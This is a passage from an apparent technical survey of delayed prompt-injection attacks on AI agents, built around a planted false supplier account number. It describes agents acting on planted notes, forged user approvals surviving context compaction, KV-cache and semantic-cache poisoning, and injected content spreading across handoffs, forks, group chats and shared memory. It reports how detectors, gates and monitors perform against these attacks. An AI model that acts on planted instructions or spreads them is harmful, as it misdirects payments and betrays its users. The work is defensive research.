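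Ji also recommended leaving failed actions in the context, because a model that can see its mistakes is less likely to repeat them. This reason for keeping the history intact has nothing to do with price, and it also applies to security. In Dabirsiaghi's compaction tests, the best protection was a record of the agent's doubts about a suspicious script. A harness that cleaned up the context after every refusal would delete that record.

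Two other practices at Manus could help planted text persist. The agent may drop a web page from its context as long as it keeps the address, so it can fetch the page again, along with anything planted there. It also keeps rewriting a to-do list, which puts its goals back at the end of the context. *SEAL* found that planted instructions weaken when the model stops mentioning them, so an instruction that got onto the list might not weaken, though nobody seems to have tested this.

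Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that when a file changes after Claude Code has read it, the harness leaves the old copy in the conversation and appends a notice that the file has changed. If a user deletes a planted line from a file that Claude Code has already read, the line therefore stays in the conversation. Claude Code also reads a project's standing instructions, kept in a file named CLAUDE.md, once at the start of a session. Later changes to that file, whether a user's correction or an attacker's edit, have no effect until the user restarts, clears or compacts the conversation.

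Claude Code does have one cheap way to remove text. The user can rewind to an earlier turn, which removes everything after it from the context and leaves a beginning that the provider still has cached. In the fifty-call session, rewinding to just before step 10 would remove the planted block and anything the model had copied from it. It would also discard twenty steps of work, and it could not recall an email the agent had already sent.

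Developers of other agents treat changes to old text as faults. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 of them, the only symptom was higher cost or a slower reply. One agent, OpenClaw, removed images from its history after three turns, which rewrote text the provider had already stored, and its developers fixed this as a bug. That change was unrelated to security, but a harness that deliberately deletes injected text changes its history in the same way, and CacheLint, the paper's tool for finding such defects, would probably report it.

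### Clearing old tool results

Providers also offer a way to shorten a thread without summarizing it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes tool-result clearing, a beta feature in which Anthropic's servers replace the oldest tool results with short placeholders once the context passes a size the developer sets. Clearing invalidates the cached text, so the developer can set a minimum amount to clear each time, which lets one recomputation cover many deletions.

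The feature clears results by age, regardless of who wrote them. A sample configuration in the documentation starts clearing at 30,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. With those settings, the office assistant's thread would pass the threshold at step 27, and the supplier's document would be cleared well before the payment. The summary from step 3 would remain, since it is the model's own output. If the summary contains the false account number, clearing the document removes the only text that showed where the number came from.

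Developers can exempt tools from clearing by name, and the sample configuration exempts web search, whose results mostly come from outsiders. An operator could instead exempt the company's own databases, so that only mail and web results are cleared. That would bring the feature closer to sorting results by trust, although the most recent results would stay in the context whatever their source.

Targeted removal has a further drawback on the newest Claude models because of their integrity check on edited history. Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* explains that the check is meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models.

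Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* advises developers who remove injected text to also remove all reasoning after the point where the text first appears. Claude then continues without that reasoning. This is sensible for security, since the model may have repeated the planted text while reasoning. But the model has to work some things out again, and Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning can greatly increase the amount of text the model writes. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's own context editing never invalidates reasoning, so a developer avoids this extra work when clearing context by age, but not when deleting a single block because an outsider wrote it.

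### Whether caching itself adds influence

A cache hit should give the model exactly what it would have computed by reading the text again. Anthropic says that the response is identical with or without caching, and OpenAI says that caching does not change how the model generates its output. If so, the model is no more likely to follow a planted instruction when it comes from the cache, and switching caching off would not protect the office assistant.

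The link between prompt caching and delayed injection is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have run the same injections with caching on and off. Caching makes old text cheap to keep, so developers keep it, and text that stays in the context can still cause the agent to act.

The closest experiment, in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026), tested a different kind of reuse, in which systems store the states from past answers and load them as context for new questions. The model processed a misleading passage followed by a harmless-looking one, and the system kept only the states for the second passage. Those states still carried some influence from the first. When a user later asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for, the model gave the attacker's answer in up to 79% of cases. For related questions,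 where the system chose stored answers by similarity, the rate was 16 to 46%. A prompt-injection detector flagged 1% of the retained passages.

These results date from October 2026 and cover three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. The retained passage also included the attacker's answer, so the discarded text was not the only influence on the models. Providers' prompt caching prevents this attack because it reuses the states for a passage only when the text before it also matches exactly.

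The experiment matters more for methods that reduce the recomputation needed after a deletion. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) proposes recomputing only some of the text after a deleted passage, and acknowledges that a surviving state can still encode what was removed. The method is meant to restore the quality of the model's answers. A model could answer ordinary questions well and still respond to a trace of planted text, so an operator would need to measure attack success before relying on such a method for security.

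Some agent systems use a semantic cache, which stores finished results and returns one whenever a new request is similar enough to an old one. An attacker can exploit this matching. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) constructed requests that the cache mistook for others, so the agent received a stored result instead of running its tool. The attack produced a false match in 90.6% of attempts, and the accuracy of the agent's results fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. An exact-match cache isn't vulnerable to this attack because it doesn't match requests by similarity.

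Timing leaks are a separate privacy problem. A faster reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text, so providers keep different organizations' caches apart.

### Stored text that many requests reuse

Unlike an ordinary thread, an explicit cache can expose many separate threads to the same planted text. With Google's explicit caching, a developer stores content, such as a collection of reference documents, as an object that later requests can refer to. If one of those documents came from an outsider and contains planted text, every request that uses the object includes that text, even in a new thread started by a different employee.

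Cost also discourages developers from repairing such an object. They have paid to process all of it and expect to spread that cost over many requests, and removing one document means processing everything after it again. OpenAI's 12-hour cache lifetime, which the company recommends for reference material reused across longer gaps, creates a similar incentive, but the developer still sends the full text with each request and can inspect it.

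A developer can limit both exposure to planted text and the cost of repair by putting the company's own material first and outside documents last, or by leaving outside documents out of the shared text. Agents forked from one conversation also share a cached beginning, so any text planted in it reaches all of them.

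## Threads shared between agents and users

So far the office assistant has been one agent with one thread and one employee. Suppose the company splits it into a mail agent, which reads messages and documents but has no access to the bank account, and a payment agent, which can send money but cannot open the mailbox. The only agent that reads the supplier's document then cannot pay anyone, but this defence fails once the mail agent's thread reaches the payment agent.

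Context commonly passes between agents and users in five ways.

| Way of sharing | What the next reader receives | What happens to the supplier's document |
|---|---|---|
| Full-history handoff | The whole thread | Arrives word for word |
| Fork | A copy of the parent's thread | Arrives word for word in every fork |
| Group conversation | One thread to which several people or agents write | Stays in the context while the agent serves everyone else |
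| Shared store | Saved entries or files | Arrives if an agent saved something from it |
| Subagent's report | The subagent's final message | Arrives as far as the subagent repeats it |

### Handoffs and forks

In a handoff, one agent transfers the conversation to a second agent, which then deals with the user directly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends calling the second agent as a tool instead when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. According to the code of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building such systems, the new agent sees the entire conversation history by default after a handoff, but a developer can supply a filter that removes part of it first.

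This behaviour has changed between versions. According to *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, a repost of OpenAI's release notes, version 0.6.0 collapsed the history at a handoff by default, and version 0.7.0 made that optional. A developer who upgraded without reading the notes would have changed what every receiving agent reads, though collapsing a history doesn't reliably remove planted text, as the compaction experiments showed.

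Suppose the employee asks the mail agent to pay the invoice. The mail agent has no payment tool, so it hands the conversation to the payment agent. Under OpenAI's default, the payment agent's first context contains the supplier's document, the mail agent's summary of it and the request to pay. An agent that can send money is now reading the supplier's text, even though nobody has changed any permissions.

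According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, from Claude Code version 2.1.302 on, Claude can by default start forks, which copy the parent's thread, in a developer's application. A developer who doesn't want forks has to add a rule that denies them. Otherwise the model decides during the task whether another agent gets a copy of the thread, including the supplier's document. Forks are cheap because they reuse the cached beginning of the parent's thread.

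A subagent that starts fresh can still receive planted content. The parent writes its assignment and, if it has read the document, may include the false account number. The subagent then sees the number as part of its task, with no sign that it came from a supplier. Fresh subagents also load the project's CLAUDE.md file unless the developer opts out, so a line planted there reaches them all.

### More readers, tools and triggers

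Sharing a thread mainly raises *q*, the probability that the trigger arrives while the planted text is in the context. The attacker's overall chance is *q* × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model then acts on the text. Suppose six employees share a thread and each has an independent 10% chance of sending a matching request. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If *p* is 20%, and counting only one opportunity, the attack's overall chance rises from 2% with one employee to about 9% with six.

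The employee who sends the trigger may also never have seen the document. Someone who had read the supplier's notice might remember that it announced new bank details, but a colleague who asks for the payment without having read the notice has nothing to check the payment against.

Sharing also lets an attacker try to use every tool of every agent that reads the text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) compares this to lateral movement, in which an intruder breaks into one computer and uses it to reach others. An attacker needs no software flaw to do this with agents, since a mail agent with few tools can steer a payment agent that reads its output as working context.

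### Group conversations

Some assistants join a group chat and take requests from everyone in it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the design of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their messaging apps. Its model receives system prompts, user messages, tool outputs and chat messages in one context, where messages from any participant in a channel carry equal weight. The paper attributes this flat context to OpenClaw's design and proposes dividing it into zones with different privileges.

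Message roles do little to help in a group thread, because the usual ones do not distinguish between people. If a purchasing manager and a guest from the supplier both write in the channel, the model may receive both people's messages under the user role.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, measured how often one participant's attack on the others succeeds. They adapted tasks from AgentDojo's Slack and workspace environments, and from an airline benchmark, so that several simulated users shared one agent and one transcript. The attacker, an ordinary participant, posted a message that set up a harmful rule. The attack succeeded if the agent later carried out the attacker's actions while serving another user. For comparison, they also ran AgentDojo's standard indirect injections. The table gives success rates in per cent.

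| Model | Workspace: injection in data | Workspace: message from another user | Slack: injection in data | Slack: message from another user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 45 | 1.9 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4 | 40 | 3.8 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.7 | 6 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 77 | 1.0 | 98 |

All four models now have successors. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the injections were well-known templates from 2024 and the researchers acknowledge that models had become good at resisting average attacks of that kind. But better resistance to injected data would not remove one cause of the high rates for messages from other users, which is that people in a group are supposed to give the agent instructions. The agent therefore can't simply ignore instructions from everyone except the current speaker. A filter for injections lowered the average success rate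 on Claude Sonnet 4 from 84.9% to 56.3%, and on GPT-4.1 from 69.4% to 43.3%.

One message often affected several people. When the team ran five tasks after a single attack, the agent carried out the attacker's actions during at least one task in about 59% of the Slack runs, 61% of the airline runs and 86% of the workspace runs. In most of these runs, the attack compromised four or all five tasks.

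Patlan's team then used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to group users by the task they were working on, and showed the agent only the current group's messages and tool results. No attack succeeded in any of the three environments. GPT-4.1's task success fell from 81.3% to 66.7% in Slack and from 46.7% to 44.1% in the airline tasks, partly because sorting errors hid messages that the agent needed. In the workspace tasks, it rose slightly, from 72.0% to 75.1%.

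The split protects only people in other groups. A supplier's representative who joins the purchasing channel is working on the same task as the employee who pays the invoices, so the sorting model should put them in the same group.

### Shared stores and other users' habits

A shared store can mislead a second user even when nobody has attacked it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested two agents running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, and saves each question with its solution for reuse. The other agent works in a simulated Slack workspace where all users share one history.

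In the paper's example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and saves the exchange. Another user later asks the same question and means the calendar year. The agent applies the first user's definition and replies that there were two patients, when the right answer is zero.

The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They paired each with up to three later requests that the agent had handled correctly without it, and ran every pair three times. The contamination rate is the share of later requests whose outcome changed because the convention was in the store. The sanitized column shows the rate when another model rewrote each exchange to remove user-specific conventions before saving it.

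| Environment | Shared state | Contaminated, raw | Contaminated, sanitized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | Saved questions and code | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital records, eICU | Saved questions and code | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | Conversation history | 57% | 6% |

The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors and requests related to them, so these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in an ordinary office. But in these tests, the agents often saved a rule without the circumstances in which it applied. Users would rarely have noticed the failures. On eICU without sanitizing, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal, and the other 2% were missing answers.

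Sanitizing worked well in Slack because the convention existed only as text. In the hospital systems, the rewriting model removed the sentence that stated the convention but left the convention itself in the saved code, which the agent then copied. A company that cleans up after the supplier's document could have the same trouble. Deleting the note about new bank details achieves little if an agent has already written the false number into a payment script that other agents use.

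Entries in some stores can be separated by owner. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, an experiment in which a shared memory returned one user's entries to another. Each of three controls stopped the leak: dividing the store between users, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership before the text reached the agent. The same controls should keep a planted note within the account of the employee whose agent saved it. That employee would still be exposed, and colleagues could no longer share useful notes through the store.

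Claude Code can give a subagent a memory folder that lasts across conversations. By default, Anthropic recommends keeping this folder inside the project, where colleagues can share it through version control. Claude Code puts the beginning of the main notes file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into the subagent's system prompt. If one person's subagent saves an attacker's note there and the team shares the folder, the note can appear in the system prompts of colleagues' subagents. The attacker still needs the first subagent to save the note, and models differ greatly in how readily they do this.

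Agents can share state that people don't usually think of as memory, such as a tool's settings. In an example from Wang's (2026) *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, two agents use a tool under the same name from a common registry. The first sets the tool to return dates in one format, and the second misreads them because it expects another. An ordinary log records only a successful tool call, not the misreading.

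### A subagent's report as trusted speech

A subagent's report keeps most of the supplier's document out of the parent agent's context. But the parent may trust the report more than the document, because the report comes from an agent the parent started, responds to the parent's request and might not mark which sentences repeat the supplier. The calendar attack by Nassi and colleagues reached Gemini's orchestrator in this way.

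Since version 2.1.210, Claude Code has scanned a subagent's final message before the parent reads it. According to Anthropic, the scan looks for imitations of tags that only the harness should produce, imitations of the markers between turns, and mentions of the permission settings. It disables the imitations and leaves the mentions as written. When it finds imitation tags or mentions of permission settings, it also adds a line telling the parent what it found. It never removes or rewords the subagent's text.

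The scan should help against forgeries like those that misled the flattening summarizers in Dabirsiaghi's tests. It won't catch a false account number, which contains no tag, marker or setting. The parent agent may resist commands in a subagent's report but still use the information in it, since it started the subagent to get that information.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Besides checking individual tool calls, it reviews a subagent's work and final report before delivery. This review could catch a subagent that did something suspicious while reading the document. If the subagent only summarized a convincing forgery, the classifier would face the limit that Fei and colleagues proved, because a genuine notice of new bank details could look the same.

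Planted content can also spread through messages between subagents, not only through reports to a parent. Subagents that have a messaging tool start with a list of the other named agents in the session and can write to them, so the agent that read the document can pass the content to one working on a different part of the task.

### Spread along a chain of agents

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, studied how one agent's message influences later ones. They simulated online discussions in which agents running on GPT-4o mini replied one after another. They instructed the first agent to be hostile in one version of each discussion and constructive in the other, and gave the later agents the same neutral instructions in both. A classifier scored every message for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the team compared 200 pairs of discussions.

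The later agents read either the transcript or a running summary. The first column of figures shows how much the hostile first agent raised the average toxicity of the later agents' messages. The second shows how much it raised the toxicity of the next message when the summary had scored below 0.5, the level at which a filter would flag it.

| What the later agents read | Rise in all later messages | Rise after a summary that passed the filter |
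|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | |
| Only the message they were answering | 0.166 | |
| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Summary and the message they were answering | 0.168 | 0.140 |

Every summary passed the filter. When the agents could read both the summary and the previous message, their next message scored 0.141 on average after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. Some of that difference came from the previous message, so the summary-only condition gives a better estimate of the summary's influence. The difference in that condition was 0.097.

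Cleaning worked much better before summarizing than after. Rewriting the summaries left a gap of 0.086, while redacting hostile messages before they entered the transcript and the summary reduced it to 0.0004. Redaction also cleaned the transcript, so it closed both routes.

Hostility is a poor stand-in for a planted instruction or a false account number, because it affects the tone of everything an agent writes, while a planted instruction is meant to change one action. The experiment is more useful as evidence about where to put a filter. Once a summary has restated a harmful message in neutral words, a filter that looks for the original signs of harm will find little.

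Wang also measured contamination along a pipeline of four agents (planner, executor, specialist and validator). Across 100 runs without a defence, the share of contaminated outputs grew from 40% at the planner to 75% at the validator. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 35 runs ended with a contaminated output although the planner's output had seemed clean, so checking only the planner would have missed them.

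A check at each boundary between agents stopped all of the spread, but it compared the outputs with reference answers prepared before the contamination. Wang calls this an upper limit for such checks. For a supplier payment, the equivalent would be a register of account numbers the company had already confirmed. It would help with known suppliers but could not confirm a genuine change of account.

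The type of content also matters. In a separate test on the small Llama 3.1 8B, planted preferences and instructions still influenced all ten runs after ten turns, but a false claim about a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, influenced none. Two Qwen models accepted such claims. A false account number for a supplier would probably persist as the preferences did, because nothing in the model's training contradicts it.

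Agents can also share a single model call instead of passing messages. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a system that planned for two robots, Alice and Bob, in one call containing both robots' observations. When only Alice's observations contained an injection, the model assigned some of the attacker's work to Bob. Giving each robot its own call stopped this spread, even though the two still shared a task list and memory. But when both robots' observations contained the injection, separate calls did not make either robot resistant. With separate calls, Alice also returned to the proper task in four of five runs instead of all five.

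## Checks that leave the shared context in place

A company can keep the office assistant as one agent with one thread and use checks to try to stop planted content. A check can run when the agent reads the supplier's document, when it saves something from the document, when the harness compacts the thread, or when the agent tries to pay. In all these designs, the agent that reads outsiders' text still chooses the actions.

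### When the agent reads

The earliest place to stop a delayed injection is the tool result that carries it. DeFuse, a detector built by Szczepaniak and colleagues, scans tool results before they enter the thread. It splits each document into 15-word windows that start five words apart. A small classifier scores every window for the pattern of a delayed instruction, and the document receives the highest score. This takes about a millisecond per document on a laptop, so a harness could scan everything the agent reads.

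The team tested DeFuse and three existing detectors on recorded AgentDojo sessions with Llama 3.3 70B, and counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged any tool result in the session. Without a defence, 34.3% of the delayed attacks succeeded, excluding runs in which the context overflowed and the model returned nothing. The 27.5% given earlier for the same model comes from a separate run. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that still succeeded with each detector.

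| Detector | As released | Trained on delayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22.7 | 7.5 |
| PIGuard | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| PIShield | 9.7 | 29.2 |
| DeFuse, 1% false-alarm budget | | 25.8 |
| DeFuse, 5% false-alarm budget | | 3.0 |

The false-alarm budget is the share of harmless tool results that a detector is allowed to flag. The existing detectors had a budget of 1%, so DeFuse's 3.0% is not directly comparable with their figures. DeFuse could not use a 1% budget because it gave 4.5% of harmless results nearly the maximum score. The closest workable threshold flagged only 0.1% of harmless results and let most attacks through. PIShield's result after retraining is unreliable because the team refitted it on short excerpts and applied it to much longer text.

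A 5% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that reads a lot. If false alarms were independent, an assistant that read 20 harmless results would have a 64% chance of at least one. The team did not rerun the recorded sessions with the flagged text withheld, so their data do not show how many legitimate tasks would fail without it.

At a 1% budget, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the delayed injections in a fixed collection of documents, the best result of the three existing detectors. For tool results from live agent sessions, the paper gives a maximum detection rate of 18.8%, which conflicts with its own detailed results of 17.6% for Prompt Guard 2, 1.2% for PIGuard and 56.6% for PIShield. The detailed results fit the attack figures in the table better, since PIShield blocked the most attacks as released. PIShield had caught the fewest injections in the document collection, 13.4%, so a test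 on documents can be a poor guide to how a detector performs inside an agent.

DeFuse's false alarms also increase with length, because a single high-scoring window is enough to flag a document. A 2,000-word document has about 400 windows. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the document would be flagged 98% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would require a chance of about 0.013% per window. The researchers chose a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on business emails and applied it unchanged to other texts at full length. DeFuse then flagged 46% of harmless Wikipedia articles and 84% of government reports. An operator would have to adjust the threshold for length, or a long contract from the supplier would almost always raise an alarm.

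DeFuse caught 88% of the injections in a test with phrasings absent from the training data, at a 4.7% false-alarm rate. But those phrasings came from the same generator as the training data, and the team has not tested DeFuse against an attacker who rewords the condition to lower the score. A false account number would probably get past DeFuse, since it contains no condition or instruction.

Detection works best alongside a hardened model. The hardened model Meta-SecAlign resisted every immediate injection but not all of the delayed ones. The retrained Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard stopped more of the delayed attacks, but let 12.9% and 8.0% of the immediate ones succeed. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that the conditional phrasing that evades the model's training also makes the sentence long and distinctive enough for a classifier to detect.

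A harness can also specify which data to let into the context. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have a model specify the data it expects before each tool call, including its format and limits. A second step extracts only that data from the result. For an invoice, the thread would receive an amount, a date and an account number, and a planted instruction elsewhere in the document would not enter it.

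This doesn't work when the user wants a summary of a whole email, so Yu and colleagues add a check for long text. They show the text to a model, and if it responds with a tool call, they remove the part that caused the call. With both steps, fewer than 1% of attacks on three open-weight models succeeded on average in AgentDojo. But all the attacks were immediate. A delayed injection is designed to cause no tool call when the model first reads it, so the check on long text would probably miss it. A false account number in the right format would also get through, because it fits the model's request.

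### When the agent saves

The harness has another chance to catch an injection when the agent writes to memory or skills, because it can inspect the write first. Li and colleagues compared three defences on four models, with 450 cases per model spread across threads, memory and skills. The first added general rules to the prompt, such as treating the current request as the main guide to what to do. The second used a safety model, Llama Guard 4, to review each tool result and attach a warning to suspicious ones. The third, a runtime monitor, used a four-billion-parameter model to review tool results and every proposed write, and blocked the writes it judged unsafe. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

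| Model | No defence | Runtime monitor | Warnings on results | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 36.9 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3 | 15.1 | 16.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 14.7 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 13.3 |
| All four | 31.8 | 16.4 | 19.8 | 21.4 |

The runtime monitor halved the average attack success rate and did best on three of the four models. The write check could not catch some of the attacks that still succeeded, because a third of the cases planted text in the thread, where it stays without any write.

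The warnings had a different gap, because Llama Guard's prompt included an instruction not to mark a result unsafe merely for containing account numbers, addresses or similar details. The instruction is sensible because ordinary business mail is full of such details, but it lets a false account number through. The runtime monitor has the same problem, since a note that the supplier has new bank details looks like something an office assistant should save.

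In CarryoverBench, Xu and colleagues tested three text-only defences on Qwen3-235B, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first used the system prompt to give general principles for treating saved notes with caution. The second told the agent at the start of each session that it could inspect its notes and tasks and edit any that looked suspicious. The third labelled the notes and task list as untrusted. Here are the results for the label, out of 66 attacks per model.

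| Model | Planted, no defence | Later acted on | Planted, with label | Later acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52 | 44 | 37 | 32 |
| GLM-5 | 21 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 2 |

The label reduced planting on every model. Once the planted content was in storage, however, Qwen3-235B acted on about 85% of it with or without the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on all of it in both conditions, though there were only two cases with the label. GLM-5 appeared to act on less of it with the label, but a repeat run without the label showed a similar drop, so the researchers attribute the difference to chance.

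The principles had a larger but less consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored none of the planted content, but its utility under attack fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. The number of planted items stored fell from 21 to 2 for GLM-5 and rose from 52 to 59 for Qwen3-235B.

None of the agents that were allowed to edit notes deleted or corrected any over five rounds. The whole benefit came from some agents storing less. An agent can only remove a bad note if it recognises that the note is bad, and a note that was convincing enough to save is likely to be convincing when the agent rereads it.

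### Warnings in text and checks in code

According to Xu and colleagues, these results arise because a warning reaches the model as text in the same context as the planted note, and the model's training determines which has more influence. This is why the same principles eliminated planting on one model and increased it on another. When the trigger arrives, using a planted note also looks exactly like using a genuine one. The assistant reads that the supplier has a new account and pays it, as it should if the note were true.

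A check in code runs outside the model, so the harness can block a write whatever the model has concluded from the text in its context. Codex's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, blocks network access by default. Dabirsiaghi points out that a command to download an attacker's script therefore fails even if a forged line has convinced the model that the user approved it.

A check enforced in code can still enforce a wrong decision. The scanner in Hermes, one of the harnesses in the CarryoverBench study, searches saved notes for suspicious patterns, but it matched none of the 89 files that contained attacks. After compaction, Progent enforced its policies exactly, but some of those policies permitted payments to the attacker. Li and colleagues' monitor blocks writes in code, but a small model decides which writes to block, and the harness enforces its decisions even when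 they are wrong.

A check is strongest when it compares the agent's text with data the harness already has, such as what the employee typed. The harness cannot determine from a document whether a supplier really changed banks.

### When the harness compacts

A harness that flattens the conversation into one string for the summarizer still has the user's real messages in memory. Dabirsiaghi used them to check the finished summary. Code compares every statement the summary attributes to the user with what the user actually wrote. If the code finds no basis for a statement, it relabels the statement as unattributed but leaves it in the summary. Relabeling a genuine approval by mistake therefore does little harm, since the approval stays visible and the agent can ask the user about it again.

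The simplest version of the check required a statement to match the user's words exactly. It caught nearly all the forged claims but also demoted 72 to 100% of the legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase. The better version demotes a statement if it resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user said. At the recommended setting, it caught 77% of the forged claims and demoted 2% of 324 legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% and demoted 9%, and the most lenient caught 56% and demoted none.

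On the same data, Gemini CLI's prompt rule against following instructions in the history stopped about 13% of the forgeries on Claude and 25% on GPT. The rule relies on the summarizer being suspicious, while the check uses a record of the user's messages that the attacker's text cannot alter. But 23% of forged claims still pass the check at its recommended setting, so neutralizing imitation labels before flattening is still the more direct fix.

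The check also covers only what the summary attributes to the user. If a notice gives a false account number and the summary correctly attributes it to the notice, the check has nothing to correct, and the number stays in the agent's context.

### When the agent acts

An authorizer can refuse the payment itself, provided that its policy comes from the user. Progent's policies lost that connection after compaction because Progent took the summary for the user's latest request. Fei and colleagues repair this with their witnessed-request gate, which leaves the summary to the agent and gives the authorizer only the user's own messages. It works in three steps:

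1. When a user message arrives, the harness attaches a tag computed from the text, its place in the session and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for other text. The harness keeps the key where the agent's tools cannot read it.
2. At compaction, trusted code copies the tagged messages word for word and adds a further tag over the complete list, in order. A model may summarize everything else for the agent.
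3. Before the authorizer writes a policy, the gate checks every message's tag, the order of the list and whether any message is missing. If everything matches, it passes on the messages. If anything fails, the authorizer installs an empty policy that permits no tool calls.

The tags stop an attacker from inserting a forged message. The tag over the list stops them from replaying an old one, such as last month's request to pay a supplier. The count stops them from dropping a message in which the employee cancelled a payment.

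The team tested the gate on 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions after compaction, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and GPT-4o writing the policies. The last row shows the same sessions without compaction.

| The policy came from | The agent read | Policies naming the attacker's details | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
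| The latest request only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| The gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| The gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| The gate | The user's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| The user's request | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

None of the 40 attacks succeeded through the gate while the agent read a summary, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%. The one attack that succeeded did so when the agent worked from the user's messages alone, and it had also worked without compaction.

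In this test, moving the summary out of the user's position without adding a gate also stopped every attack and allowed almost as many tasks (second row). The gate does better when an earlier message matters, as in the rent sessions, where the user had already given the landlord's account number. Policies written from the last request alone never restricted the recipient. Under the gate, GPT-5.4-mini tried to pay the forged account 34 times, and the authorizer blocked every attempt.

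Fei and colleagues then attacked the gate by forging, replaying, reordering and deleting records. In 608 trials, the gate let no forged message through, and it rejected the whole list whenever a genuine one was missing. They also built a simpler filter, modelled on the one OpenAI uses in Codex, which keeps the user's messages apart and ignores any record marked as a summary. Within a single process, it gave the authorizer the same text as the gate. It failed when the records passed through a file the agent could write to, because an injected agent could plant old messages there. If the harness stores the user's messages where the agent cannot write, the simpler filter is enough without tags.

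The gate cannot help when the employee relies on a document for the account number, because the limit on checking text still applies. An operator can extend the tags to tools it trusts, but only for the parts of a result that no outsider wrote. For example, the operator could tag a number from the company's own supplier register but not the body of an email, even though the company's mail program delivered it.

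Progent can also widen a policy during a task based on tool results, and in 8 of 80 rent sessions this added the forged account before any compaction. The gate doesn't prevent this because it protects what the authorizer reads at the start of a request, so an operator would have to restrict these later updates separately.

### Asking the user

The last check before an action is to ask the user to approve it. This works well against actions that are out of place. If the assistant asks to forward the company's mail just after the employee has said thanks, the employee has good reason to refuse. It works less well for the supplier's invoice, because the employee expects a payment. The supplier and the amount are correct, and only the account number is wrong, which the employee may never have seen before.

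Often nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. In CarryoverBench, the prompt that wakes the agent for scheduled tasks tells it to carry them out without asking for confirmation. Dabirsiaghi notes that Pi has no approval prompts, and that each of the other eight harnesses in the study offers a mode that approves actions automatically. Developers use such modes so that an agent can work unattended for hours, and those long runs are also the most likely to reach compaction.

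Confirmation is also weaker when the model, rather than code, decides when to ask, because a forged statement that the user has already approved the action removes the model's reason to ask. Models differ in how readily they ask. GLM-5 tended to request confirmation before sending data to an unfamiliar address and skipped the call if nobody answered, which helps explain why it acted on fewer than half of the planted memory notes. The same habit also made it fail some legitimate tasks. A harness whose code asks before every payment would not be vulnerable to a forged approval, but it would interrupt the employee more often.

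Asking the user a question can even help the attacker. In Li and colleagues' cases with a missing private detail, the agents got everything they needed from the simulated user in 50.9% of runs across threads, memory and skills. The attack succeeded in 62.4% of those runs. A real user might also see nothing odd in an assistant asking for a file name. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini exploited consent in a similar way, by hiding a request behind a harmless question.

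A useful confirmation therefore has to show the exact action, including the account number, and the harness has to generate it instead of relying on the model's description of what it is about to do. The employee handling the invoice would still have nothing to compare the number with, so the harness could also look up the account the company last used for this supplier and flag that the new one is different.

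## Separating the planner from untrusted content

Filters, gates and approval prompts leave the supplier's document in the context of the model that can send money. A company can also build the assistant so that the document never enters that context. The planner, the model that chooses the actions, then works from the employee's requests, and another part of the system reads whatever the task requires. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory to the same cause, a missing boundary between parts of a system.

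### How an untrusted label spreads

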